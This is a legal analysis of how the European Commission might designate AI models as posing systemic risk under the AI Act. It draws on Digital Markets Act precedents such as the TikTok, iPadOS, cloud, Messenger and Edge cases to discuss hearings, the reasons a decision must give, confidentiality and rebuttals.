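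The layout is also weak evidence because this part of the Act is loosely drafted. Article 90, in the European Commission's text, requires the AI Office to inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states, of any measure "according to Articles 91 to 94" after a qualified alert. But Article 94 creates no power to take a measure. It would also be odd if a provider had at least 10 working days to comment before the Commission requested a single safety measure, but no guaranteed minimum before a decision that imposes all the systemic-risk duties.

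Article 94 therefore probably covers designations, though a court could reasonably disagree. If it does, the provider gets a fixed minimum period to respond, with an express exception for urgent cases. The Commission couldn't sensibly rely on that exception while denying that the minimum applies.

Using the exception would rarely prevent harm anyway. It would bring the decision forward by two weeks, but the provider would still need time after designation to evaluate its model and reduce the risks. If a model were already dangerous, an order restricting it would help more than designation, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures when it finds a likely infringement.

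Article 18 doesn't mention access to the file. The legislators seem to have noticed this when they wrote the new rules for AI systems in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 75d gives companies the Article 18 rights plus access to the file on negotiated terms, and it requires full respect for their rights of defence. A provider facing designation has to rely on Article 41 of the Charter for equivalent protection.

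| | Fine proceedings under the implementing regulation | Article 94, if it covers designation | Article 41 of the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days | Enough to reply effectively, with no fixed minimum |
| Length of the reply | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Access to the file | Cited documents for the provider, and more for its outside advisers | Not mentioned | Yes, subject to confidentiality and business secrets |
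| Urgent cases | No exception to the 21 days | Decision first, then a hearing and a prompt review | No express exception |

### What happened in the TikTok case

The closest precedent is the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), case T-1077/23. In 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, which owns the video platform TikTok, as a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers are large platform companies with special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA).

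Article 34(1) of the DMA lists the decisions before which the Commission must hear a company. The list doesn't include designations in which the Commission rejects a company's rebuttal without opening a full investigation. The court held that ByteDance had a right to be heard anyway. It cited another paragraph of Article 34, which protects the rights of defence in any proceedings, and settled case law under which the right applies even if the relevant legislation doesn't provide for it. The AI Act has no equally broad clause for model providers, but the case law doesn't depend on one.

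ByteDance had many opportunities to put its case. It met the Commission at least four times between December 2022 and June 2023. On 3 July, it notified the Commission that TikTok might fall under the DMA. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied on 2 August. They met again on 17 August. The Commission adopted its decision on 5 September, 64 days after the notification.

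ByteDance had one week, or five working days, to answer the preliminary views, which is half the minimum in Article 18. The judgment doesn't establish that a week is enough, because ByteDance complained that it had never had a chance to comment on particular points, not that the deadline was too short.

A model provider would also start from a worse position than ByteDance. ByteDance had opened the procedure itself by submitting a notification with extensive arguments and evidence, so it knew most of the issues before it received the preliminary views. In a qualitative designation, the provider may first learn from the Commission's letter that anyone considers its model comparable to the most advanced ones. Giving it a week to answer a technical evaluation would then be very hard to justify.

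ByteDance lost on two of its four points because it had been able to comment. It said the Commission had never discussed its intention to exclude certain "qualitative" evidence, but ByteDance's minutes of the August meeting showed that the two sides had talked about the relevant part of the DMA. It also complained about a comparison of TikTok's size with other social networks, but the preliminary views had already described TikTok as about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and ByteDance had responded.

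The court agreed with ByteDance on a third point. ByteDance had argued that it lacked an ecosystem, meaning a family of connected services that keeps users and businesses attached to a platform, and the two sides had discussed what that meant for the designation. The Commission then found in its decision that ByteDance did have an ecosystem, a view it had never put to the company. The court held that this infringed the right to be heard, even though the general subject had come up before.

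On the last point, the Commission had cited two online articles for the claim that users spent much more time on TikTok than on other social networks. It didn't dispute that it had failed to ask ByteDance specifically about this.

### When a breach matters

Neither lapse was enough to annul the decision, because ByteDance didn't show that either one might have changed the outcome. According to the General Court, a company doesn't have to show that the Commission would have decided differently without the breach, only that this possibility "cannot be totally ruled out" because the company could have defended itself better.

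ByteDance would have gained nothing by winning the argument about the ecosystem finding. In its other reasons, the Commission had made the assumption most favourable to the company, that it had no ecosystem, and the court had already found those reasons sufficient by themselves.

The court asked ByteDance what it would have argued about intensity of use if the Commission had consulted it. The company pointed to low spending by advertisers and other businesses, but the disputed finding was about ordinary users. It also said that watching videos wasn't a good measure of social networking, which was hard to argue after accepting that TikTok was a social network built around videos. ByteDance never denied that people spent more time on TikTok. The finding was also only a supplementary reason, which the Commission had introduced with "moreover".

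In *UPS* (C-265/17 P), by contrast, the EU courts annulled a Commission decision that blocked the parcel company UPS from taking over a rival, TNT Express. The Commission had relied partly on an economic model of the takeover's effect on prices. It changed the model after its last exchange with UPS about it and didn't disclose the change before deciding. UPS could have used the final model to look for errors in an important part of the case against it, whereas ByteDance had nothing useful to add on its two points.

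A dispute over a capability test could easily resemble *UPS*. Suppose the AI Office first tests a model with one attempt per question and shows the provider the results. It later allows ten attempts, gets a higher score and puts only the new score in the decision. The provider could object that the Commission gave the comparison model one attempt, or that ten attempts don't reflect normal use. If the score was central to the finding of equivalence, a court couldn't easily rule out that hearing these objections would have changed the outcome.

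The Commission would also find it harder than in ByteDance's case to dismiss an undisclosed point as secondary. ByteDance met the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the law presumed that it was a gatekeeper and it had to rebut that presumption. The Commission has no such presumption to rely on when it designates a model on qualitative criteria. If it relies on benchmark scores, a test of autonomy and the number of business users, but discloses only the scores and the user numbers, nobody can be sure that those two would have been enough to justify the designation.

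It could reduce this risk by explaining in the decision why it would reach the same conclusion without the autonomy test. The explanation would have to be a real alternative assessment, since a standard sentence would prove very little. In court, the provider should state the specific objection it would have raised. "The test gave our model a calculator and the other model none" is much better than a general complaint about secrecy.

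### Preliminary views

A sound hearing begins with a letter that the provider can answer, so the letter should identify the exact model and version. For ESM3, that would mean specifying either the downloadable version or one of the larger ones.

The letter should then give the Commission's provisional findings on each of the seven Annex XIII criteria, including findings that favour the provider. It also needs to explain how the Commission reads the law, such as what "equivalent" means and whether the Commission thinks it must prove systemic risk separately. In *Bytedance*, the General Court said the right to be heard covers all matters of fact and law on which a decision rests. It doesn't cover the final position the authority intends to adopt, so the Commission needn't send a draft decision.

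A summary like "the model performs at the level of leading systems on relevant benchmarks" would be too vague. The provider needs to know which benchmarks, which systems and what scores. Otherwise it can only guess what to rebut, and the Commission will learn little from its reply.

### Test methods and results

If the Commission has evaluated the model itself, the provider needs enough detail to repeat the main tests or find mistakes in them. That means at least:

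- the version and date of each model tested, including those used for comparison
- the instructions, tools and number of attempts given to each model
- the scoring method, and who did the scoring
- the individual results and their margin of error, as well as the averages
- any tests that the Commission ran but left out of its case

The last item matters because a laboratory can run a dozen tests and report only the three most striking results. The provider has no other way to learn about the other nine, especially if the Commission made it turn off logging during the evaluation. The letter should also name any outside experts who took part, although the provider may already have had a chance to object to them.

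A qualified alert from the scientific panel raises a similar problem. The implementing regulation would keep the panel's internal documents and correspondence out of the file in fine proceedings, and the Commission might want to withhold them before a designation too. That seems acceptable for drafts and emails between members. But if the Commission relies on facts in the alert, the provider should see those facts and the panel's reasons for believing them. If the alert only prompted an investigation and the Commission then collected its own evidence, the provider has a weaker claim to see the alert's text.

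### Rivals' secrets and dangerous questions

Proving equivalence requires comparing the provider's model with leading models, and some of the best data on those models belongs to the provider's competitors. A competitor may have given the Commission unpublished test results or details of its training. The Commission can't simply forward this information to the provider, but it also can't rely on it against the provider without giving the provider a way to check it.

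The system of outside advisers in the European Commission's implementing regulation is a good model for this. A technical expert could examine the rival's data and tell the Commission whether the comparison was fair, without passing the data on to the provider. Suitable experts may be hard to find, since many of the people who know most about evaluating frontier models work for companies that make them, and others may hope to work for one. Requiring advisers to report a later job with a competitor helps the Commission notice a conflict of interest but doesn't prevent one.

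In fine proceedings, disputes over confidentiality also take about two weeks at minimum. A company gets a week to object before the Commission discloses information the company considers confidential. If it objects, the Commission may still decide to disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the company of that decision. The Commission would be wise to settle these questions before it sends its preliminary views. Better still, it could avoid most of these disputes by running the comparison on models that anyone can use.

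Dangerous test content raises a different concern, because disclosing it could harm the public. A biology test might include questions about making a virus spread more easily, and publishing the scoring key, which contains the correct answers, would be reckless. Even harmless questions lose their value if they leak, because developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without a real gain in ability.

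Yet the provider has a legitimate interest in seeing the scoring key. If the key to a 200-question test has 10 wrong answers, a model's score can be off by up to five percentage points. An error that large could decide whether two models look equivalent, and only someone who sees the key can find the wrong answers.

The rules for fines don't quite fit this situation. The exception for especially sensitive documents weighs the harm to the party that submitted them, but here the Commission may have written the test itself. The general exclusion of "confidential information" might cover the test. Neither provision binds the Commission in a designation procedure, and the Charter allows for legitimate interests of confidentiality, which should include public safety.

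The Commission could reasonably give the provider the topics, the scoring rules, the results and a few harmless sample questions. An outside biologist with suitable security arrangements could inspect the full test at the Commission's premises, a method the implementing regulation already permits. The biologist could report, for example, that the answer key is wrong for question 37 without revealing the question to the provider. If the Commission refused even this, it would be safer not to rely heavily on the test.

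### Time to reply

The Commission should give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, whatever view it takes of Article 94. If it sent its preliminary views on Monday 1 March 2027, that period would end on 15 March, and the 21 days available in fine proceedings would end on 22 March. The shorter period would save only a week, which is hardly worth the risk of a lawsuit over whether it was fair.

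Ten working days may be enough if the case rests on user numbers and published documents that the provider knows well, but probably not if the provider has to hire outside experts, negotiate access to confidential data and repeat a complicated evaluation. Three or four weeks would be more realistic in that case. The provider can't expect the Commission to wait for a new months-long scientific study, but it should have time to identify what the study would need to examine.

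The provider's time to respond should run from the day it receives the important evidence. If the letter arrives on 1 March and the test results on 12 March, a deadline of 15 March leaves one working day to respond to the results. A meeting can help, particularly when engineers disagree about how a test was run. The Commission should keep minutes, since ByteDance's own minutes were useful evidence for the Commission.

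### When the grounds change

The Commission doesn't have to hold another hearing every time it rejects an argument, since the exchange might then never end. If the provider says that a benchmark measures ability poorly and the Commission disagrees based on the existing evidence, it can explain why in the decision.

The AI Office does need to go back to the provider if it adds a new fact or test, or changes its method in a way that affects the result. Suppose the provider replies that its model can't reliably use software tools, and the AI Office then runs a new test to check. The provider raised the subject, but it hasn't seen the new evidence being used against it. This is close to what happened with ByteDance, where discussing the company's ecosystem didn't make up for failing to disclose the finding about it.

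If the Commission updates its comparison because a better model has come out since the preliminary views, the new scores are also new evidence, even if the conclusion stays the same.

A short supplementary letter would normally be enough, with the new results attached and a deadline for comments on those results alone. But if Article 94 applies, the provider could argue that each new ground entitles it to another 10 working days. The Commission should therefore finish as much testing as it can before sending the first letter.

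## Writing reasons that a court can check

After the hearing, the Commission has to explain its decision in writing. Article 296 TFEU requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Both apply to a designation, even though Article 52(4) of the AI Act doesn't mention reasons. If Article 94 covers designations, the Commission must also state their exact grounds, but this requirement adds little to the Treaty duty.

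### What the decision has to disclose

Under settled case law, the provider must be able to see why the Commission designated its model and whether it has grounds to sue, and the judges must be able to review the decision. The reasoning therefore has to be clear and free of contradictions, but the Commission doesn't have to set out every relevant fact and point of law. It can write less where the provider already knows the background, for example from detailed preliminary views.

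EU courts accept brief reasons for a decision that follows an established practice, but expect fuller reasons when an institution goes noticeably further than in its earlier decisions. The first qualitative designation will have no established practice to follow, so the Commission should explain even basic points, such as what it means by "equivalent".

The Commission has to answer only the provider's arguments that could change the result. For example, if the provider says that half the test questions were in its model's training data, so the score overstates the model's ability, the Commission must address that in its decision. It probably doesn't have to address a complaint that it got the model's release date wrong by a week.

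In principle, the provider must receive the reasons together with the decision, and the Commission can't fill a gap once the provider has sued. The provider has about two months to decide whether to go to court, and it can't decide sensibly if it will learn the reasons only from the Commission's defence. An authority that could supply reasons later might also decide first and look for a justification afterwards. The Commission's lawyers can still elaborate on a reason given in the decision, for example by showing the calculation behind a margin of error, but they can't rely on a test that the decision didn't mention, even if its result supports the designation.

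### Missing reasons and wrong reasons

The duty to state reasons requires the Commission to show in its decision how it reached its conclusion. Whether the reasons are correct is a separate question, so a decision can meet this duty with full, clear reasons that are wrong.

Suppose the Commission writes that a model matches the frontier because it scored 81% on a named test and the leading model scored 83%. If the model scored 61%, the reason is wrong, and the provider has to challenge it with evidence. If the Commission writes only that "performance on relevant benchmarks is comparable", the reason is missing. The provider then doesn't have to prove anything about its model, and the court can raise the defect even if the provider doesn't.

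If a court annuls a designation for lack of reasons, the Commission can designate the model again on the same evidence, as long as it explains its decision properly. But it needs better evidence if the court finds that the old evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A provider with a strong case on the facts therefore shouldn't spend most of its effort attacking the stated reasons. It will often have to challenge both the reasons and the evidence, because it can't easily refute a score that isn't in the decision. Vague reasons may also suggest that officials breached their separate duty to examine the evidence carefully.

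### How the Commission justified designating iPadOS

The Commission's 2024 decision on iPadOS, Apple's iPad operating system, is the best available guide for a qualitative designation. It was the first designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) that didn't rely on the law's numerical presumption, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025).

Apple told the Commission in July 2023 that iPadOS was an operating system covered by the DMA but did not meet its thresholds. The Commission opened an investigation on 5 September. Its opening decision, *Case DMA.100047* (2023), gave six provisional reasons in cautious language, such as that Apple "appears" to benefit from network effects and "seems" to benefit from scale. The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings on 13 December, and Apple replied on 17 January 2024 after seeing the file. The Commission designated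 iPadOS on 29 April.

A service must meet three requirements to be designated under the DMA. The table combines findings from the Polish version of the European Commission's official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), with user figures from the Commission's press release, *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act*.

| Requirement | What the Commission found |
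|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | Apple's EU turnover was well above €7.5 billion in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and its market value exceeded €75 billion in 2022 |
| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | Business users exceeded the threshold elevenfold; end users were close to theirs and likely to increase; both groups were locked in; Apple benefited from network effects and economies of scale |
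| Entrenched and durable position | iPadOS had been one of the two leading tablet operating systems in the EU for more than 10 years |

The gateway requirement was the difficult one because iPadOS had fewer than 45 million monthly end users in the EU. The Commission acknowledged this and explained why it wasn't decisive. According to LexBlog's paragraph references, the decision has four paragraphs on the number of end users and 55 on lock-in. Paragraph counts are a crude measure of weight, but the emphasis makes sense because the Commission had to show that businesses depended on iPadOS even though it fell below the user threshold.

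The Commission found that tablet owners tend to stick with one brand and replace their devices slowly, and that Apple limits how well other companies' products work with its own. App developers could reach iPad owners, who have a high willingness to pay, only through iPadOS. Apple's own programming tools and languages also made it hard for developers to leave.

The Commission added that iPads made up 30–40% of tablets sold in the EU in 2022. This helps put the missing users in context, but almost any product has a large share of a narrow enough market. The developer of a protein model like ESM3 would raise this objection if the Commission called its model dominant among protein models.

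The DMA allows a designation even when a service misses the thresholds, so Apple's known argument, that iPadOS missed them, was correct but could not prevent the designation. The official summary mentions Apple's reply to the preliminary findings but none of the arguments in it, so it gives little indication of how fully the Commission answered them. LexBlog's February 2025 list of Apple's DMA lawsuits includes none against the iPadOS designation, which suggests that no court has tested the reasoning.

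The Commission couldn't simply copy this decision for an AI model. The DMA let it use "some or all" of a list of factors, and it apparently stopped treating Apple's conglomerate structure, one of its six opening reasons, as a separate factor. The AI Act requires it to consider all seven Annex XIII criteria, so if a criterion carries little weight, the Commission should explain why rather than omit it.

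Lock-in isn't an Annex XIII criterion either. The DMA's list ends with a catch-all for other structural characteristics, but Annex XIII has nothing similar, so the Commission would have to treat lock-in as part of a model's impact on the internal market. Forecasts would also be less useful, because the DMA expressly covers a position that a company will foreseeably hold soon, while under the AI Act a model must have equivalent capabilities or impact now.

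### The cloud designations

The Commission has since used the same route for cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power and software over the internet. On 18 November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which had not reached the DMA's thresholds. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud Markets* that individual users are hard to count because cloud companies sell mainly through contracts with businesses. In its opening decisions, the Commission instead cited market shares and integrated products that could lock customers in, according to MLex's *Amazon, Microsoft decisions on cloud scrutiny published by EU* (2025).

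The Commission announced its preliminary findings on 25 June 2026 in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited turnover, investment, operational capacity and high switching costs. It also said the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider. Both companies could then examine the file and reply in writing.

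On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated both services, as it announced in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). This was 385 days after it opened the investigations, or about three weeks beyond the DMA's 12-month target. The companies have six months to comply. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) lists the main grounds:

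- AWS and Azure are the EU's largest cloud providers and have led the market for nearly two decades.
- Their scale and range of services make customers dependent on them.
- Proprietary technical features make it hard to switch.
- Heavy investment in AI reinforces all of this.

The announcement gives much less detail than a statement of reasons would. KBY Technologies' *EU Digital Markets Act* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't state the thresholds the Commission used. This omission isn't a legal defect, because a court would look at the full decisions addressed to the companies.

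Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* that Amazon plans to sue. According to a third-hand report from KBY Technologies, AWS called the decision "wrong on the facts and the law", which is a complaint that the reasons are wrong rather than missing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, makes a more specific objection in *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026), arguing that other businesses don't rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. The Commission has to answer this because, if it is true, AWS and Azure would fail the gateway requirement. The Commission has said publicly that businesses use them to run digital services in areas such as travel, finance and retail. The DMA also lists cloud computing among the services it covers, which makes it hard to argue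 that cloud services can never be gateways. The Chamber's objection could still succeed for AWS and Azure if the Commission has weak evidence that they link businesses to end users.

### Similar models left undesignated

Microsoft complains that the Commission ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Kirkwood gives worldwide market shares of about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. Azure is seven points behind AWS and seven ahead of Google Cloud, so a ranking alone doesn't explain why the Commission stopped after the top two. The Commission may have a good reason, such as a larger gap within the EU or Google's shorter time near the top, but it should give that reason in the decision.

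EU law requires equal treatment of comparable cases unless there is an objective reason to treat them differently. Microsoft's equal-treatment argument has a weakness under the DMA, because the Commission "shall" designate any company that meets the requirements. If Google Cloud also meets them, the Commission should designate it too, and Microsoft can't avoid designation by pointing to another company's unlawful exemption. Under the AI Act, the Commission only "may" designate a model. A provider that it singles out therefore has a better argument, because the Commission can't say that the law left it no choice.

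ByteDance has twice cited the Commission's treatment of other companies. It told the General Court that the Commission had accepted similar arguments from them, but lost its case over TikTok. It also argued that TikTok Ads was smaller than Microsoft Advertising, which the Commission had declined to designate. The Commission didn't designate TikTok Ads either, but the comparison with Microsoft may not have mattered. LexBlog reports that the Commission's reasons included the service's limited scale and its small share of the largest advertisers' budgets. Still, whenever the Commission explains why it declined to designate a service, other companies can cite that explanation in their own cases.

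Suppose three models below the computation threshold score 81%, 82% and 83% on the same test, and the Commission designates only the middle one. It could justify this if that model had ten times as many business users as the others. It could also say it was still examining the other two, which would be reasonable for a few months but hard to believe after two years. The decision should name the similar models the Commission considered, because the provider may not otherwise know about them.

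### What a model decision should contain

The decision should repeat the main points of the preliminary views, including the models compared, the test results and their margin of error. It should explain why the comparison models count as the most advanced, since matching the world's twentieth-best model would prove very little. It should also explain why the Commission chose its limit on how large a gap between models can be while still counting as equivalent. Most of the technical detail can go in an annex, as long as the provider receives it with the decision.

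In the "overall assessment" that recital 111 calls for, the Commission should say which criteria mainly support its conclusion, which weigh against it and which make no difference. If one of the main criteria would be enough by itself, the Commission should say that too, so that a mistake about another criterion doesn't lead a court to annul the whole decision. The recital doesn't require a formula, and numerical weights, such as 35% for benchmarks and 15% for user numbers, would look precise without being any easier to justify.

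The Commission also needs to discuss the evidence against designation, as it did with the iPadOS user numbers. For a chatbot model, this might be a low computation figure, poor results on long tasks or disagreement from a member of the scientific panel. The provider will raise this evidence in court even if the decision omits it.

Uncertainty about a model's risks isn't by itself a reason to designate it, since one could say the same about almost any model. The Commission should separate doubt about the model's capabilities from doubt about the harm they might cause. It bears the burden of showing equivalence, so if the test results fit both a model at the frontier and one far behind it, the Commission should test more before deciding.

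Doubt about harm can support designation more easily. The Commission could explain what is still unknown, how long it would take to find out and what might happen in the meantime. It could add that designation would help produce the missing evidence, because the provider would have to evaluate the model. But it should also consider the burden of a mistaken designation, especially on a small company or an open-source developer.

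### Secrets and dangerous detail

The Commission owes the duty to give reasons mainly to the provider. The DMA requires the Commission to publish the main content of its decisions while protecting business secrets, but Article 52 of the AI Act requires only a list of systemic-risk models. The Commission would do well to publish its reasons anyway, with some redactions, because other providers can't check for unequal treatment if they see only a list of names.

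The iPadOS case has good and bad examples of redaction. In the public version of the opening decision, the Commission gave Apple's number of end users as "[less than 45] million", which could mean 44 million or 4 million. Open Web Advocacy, a web-standards campaign group, complained about this redaction in its *Response to EU regarding Apple iPadOS*. The group cited market research suggesting that the number was close to 45 million, and wanted the Commission to check Apple's estimate against sales and unused iPads. The 30–40% range for tablet sales works much better, because it hides the exact number but still lets readers follow the argument.

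For an AI model, a public version could give training computation as "between 5 and 9 × 10^24 operations". Readers could then see that the model was below the threshold but within a factor of two of it.

If the proof of equivalence depends on a competitor's confidential score, the provider can't read the most important reason in the decision. This is another argument for basing the comparison on models that anyone can test and using confidential data only as support.

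The Commission can usually leave dangerous details out of its reasons. For example, it could report that a model solved 34 of 50 difficult laboratory problems and that trained biologists solved 20, without describing the problems.

### A weak paragraph and a better one

Both of the following paragraphs, with all their figures, are invented. The first is the kind of reasoning the Commission should avoid:

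> Model M is a highly capable system with a growing number of users. It performs strongly on relevant benchmarks, and experts have raised concerns about misuse. Having regard to all the criteria in Annex XIII and to the uncertainty about the model's effects, the Commission considers that its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The provider can't tell which benchmarks or experts the Commission means, and the paragraph would fit dozens of other models equally well. A corrected version could read:

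> The Commission compared Model M with the three highest-scoring models on the EU market on 3 March. All four answered the same 500 questions under the same conditions. Model M got 82.4% right and the best model 84.2%, a gap of 1.8 points (margin of error 4.6 points). Before testing, the Commission had set a limit of eight points, the gap between the best and third-best models in an earlier trial. Criteria (d) and (e) therefore strongly support equivalence. Criteria (a) to (c) weigh against it, because Model M is smaller and was trained with less data and computation, but they carry less weight here because the tests measured capability directly. The user numbers under (f) and (g) are modest and do not affect the conclusion, which concerns capabilities and not impact. The provider rightly says that Model M did worse on long tasks, completing 31 of 80 against 39 for the best model. The Commission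 accepts that Model M may be weaker on such tasks, but finds it equivalent on the broad range of tasks in the main test. The Commission is uncertain how often users would misuse these capabilities. A reliable study would take about a year, and the provider's own evaluations under Article 55 would produce useful evidence sooner.

The provider could still argue that eight points is too generous a limit, or that long tasks matter more than the Commission thinks.

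## Asking the Commission to think again

A provider can try to change the Commission's mind without going to court. If its model is above the computation threshold, it can send a rebuttal with its notification, arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated the model on qualitative criteria, the provider can request a reassessment starting six months after the decision. There is no known court ruling on either procedure, but much of the rebuttal rule's wording comes from the Digital Markets Act, and companies have been disputing that wording since 2023.

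### What a rebuttal has to show

In the European Commission's text, Article 52(2) covers a model that meets the condition of high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". Read literally, this describes a model that is as capable as the most advanced models but harmless, and few such models can exist.

A more common case is a large model that turned out mediocre, perhaps because its developer used poor data. Its provider would in effect be disputing the presumption in Article 51(2) by arguing that the model never had high-impact capabilities. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat rebuttal mainly as a question of capability, which a provider can address with actual or forecast benchmark results. That makes sense, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

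Safeguards are a weaker argument. Suppose a provider says that its frontier-level model poses no systemic risk because a filter blocks dangerous biology questions. The filter is arguably not a characteristic of the model. Also, the provider's duty to keep reducing the risk comes from Article 55, so a successful rebuttal would remove the duty to maintain the filter. The provider would do better to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge and that users couldn't easily add it.

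The AI Act's rule differs from the DMA's in a few places:

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Turnover or market value, and user numbers | More than 10^25 training operations |
| What the company presents | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk |
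| Source of the arguments | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| Required strength | The arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption | No mention of "manifestly", but the provider must "demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk |
| Next step if the arguments are good | The Commission may open an investigation, which it tries to finish within five months | The model avoids the extra duties, with no investigation stage |

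Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects a rebuttal if the arguments are insufficiently substantiated *and* the provider hasn't demonstrated the absence of systemic risk. The Act also doesn't specify what happens if the arguments are well supported but don't demonstrate that absence. The Commission could sensibly ask for more evidence, and no deadline in the Act would prevent this.

### A "high degree of plausibility"

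The General Court gave the leading interpretation of the DMA's wording in *Bytedance v European Commission* (2024), the TikTok case. ByteDance argued that "doubts" or "prima facie" evidence should be enough for the Commission to open an investigation. The court disagreed because the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question, but the Commission can't demand evidence that disproves it "once and for all".

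The General Court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use, allowing arguments without figures as long as they relate directly to the presumption. The DMA's preamble excludes economic arguments about market definition and efficiency, but its list of relevant factors isn't complete. The only factor it lists for the presumption of an entrenched position is the number of years the company has met the thresholds. Those years also trigger the presumption, so no company could rebut it if nothing else counted.

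By the same logic, the Commission couldn't answer every AI provider's rebuttal by pointing to the model's training computation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma* (2026) criticizes similar circular reasoning in the case of Messenger, Meta's messaging service. The court used much the same facts, such as Messenger's separate app and its tools for businesses, both to classify Messenger as a separate service and to reject Meta's rebuttal.

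ByteDance appealed, and the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). In a non-binding opinion on 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the judges to dismiss the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) gives a detailed critical account of the opinion.

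Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard, but calls it "unfortunate" that the General Court used the word "exceptionally". Biondi explains that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If a company's arguments meet the standard, Biondi says, the Commission must open an investigation, even though the DMA says only that it "may". Four months earlier, in *Meta Platforms v European Commission* (2026), the General Court had read "may" as giving the Commission discretion.

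The Court asked Biondi to address only some of ByteDance's grounds of appeal, so there is no opinion on the others. The judgment appears to be pending.

### Is the standard too strict?

Schrepel objects that the standard has almost no basis in earlier case law. In a search of 1,061 judgments, the phrase "high degree of plausibility" appeared only in the TikTok judgment under appeal. In competition law, the authority must prove an infringement. A large market share can count as evidence of dominance, but the company can rebut it under the ordinary rules of evidence and bring new evidence to court. Biondi reads the DMA as reversing all of this. Schrepel attributes the reversal to the DMA's design and doesn't accuse Biondi of misreading it.

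The strict standard has a good practical justification. A company knows its own service far better than the Commission does, and almost any company could raise some doubt about its position. If that were enough, most notifications would lead to another five months of investigation. According to Courthouse News, the Commission argued at the hearing that the DMA was meant to stop platforms from becoming untouchable. ByteDance replied that the presumptions were also catching fast-growing challengers.

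For the DMA, the Commission probably has the better argument. A service with 45 million users and 10,000 business customers is at least likely to be an important gateway between them, because a gateway's importance depends largely on having many users on both sides.

Training computation is a less direct measure. It shows how much computation a developer used to train a model, but models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability. The weaker the link between a threshold and what it stands for, the harder it is to justify a demanding standard for rebuttal. The Commission could answer that a wrongly exempted AI model might cause much worse harm than a wrongly exempted social network. That supports caution when the provider's evidence is weak, but it doesn't make computation a better measure of capability.

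For models above the threshold, a court would probably still start from the TikTok standard, because "exceptionally" and "sufficiently substantiated" appear in both laws. But Article 52 omits "manifestly", one of the two words the General Court relied on, so a provider could reasonably argue for a somewhat lower standard.

### Why Messenger failed and Edge succeeded

Two other DMA cases give a better idea of what evidence is convincing. Meta argued that Messenger wasn't an important gateway because people also used many other ways to communicate. It cited data showing that 73% of users had more than one messaging service, but the data covered only Germany in 2021, and Meta had none on how much time people spent on each service. The General Court agreed with the Commission that this was too little to call the presumption into question across the EU.

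Meta also said that in 2020 consumers and businesses had 67 million conversations a day by email, compared with at most 5 million on Messenger. The court thought this a poor comparison because people can email users of other providers, but Messenger users can't message people on other services. Messenger's business users also far exceeded the threshold of 10,000, which weakened Meta's case because how far a service exceeds the threshold affects how hard the presumption is to rebut.

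Microsoft had more success with its web browser, Edge. Edge met the DMA's thresholds, but in December 2022 it accounted for only 5.8% of web page views in Europe, compared with 59% for Google's Chrome and 22% for Apple's Safari, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). The Commission accepted Microsoft's rebuttal in February 2024 after an investigation of about five months. The developer of the rival browser Opera sued, and the General Court upheld the Commission's decision in September 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026) confirms that the Commission was entitled to compare Edge with other browsers.

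Opera had argued that this comparison was really a market-share analysis. The court replied that the Commission hadn't defined a market, and that nothing in the DMA makes the absolute number of users more important than every other factor. A model provider has a stronger basis for making such a comparison, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold, and it scores 58% on a broad test where the leading models score about 90%. The developer gives every model the same tools and finds similar gaps on coding, science and long tasks. Its case looks like Edge's. If the developer instead sends one poor result on a German-language test for a model trained with fifty times the threshold, its case looks much more like Messenger's.

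The Commission also accepted Microsoft's argument that it had limited control over Edge, which relies on Blink, a browser engine that the Chromium project manages. This argument is unlikely to help much when a company builds its AI model on somebody else's. Control over a browser engine affects a company's power over businesses and users, but a model can be equally dangerous whoever made its underlying parts.

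### Evidence that arrives late

According to Schrepel, Biondi would require a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification and would accept none afterwards. The General Court has already applied part of this rule. It refused to consider a document about how businesses can contact people on Messenger, because Meta had first produced it in court.

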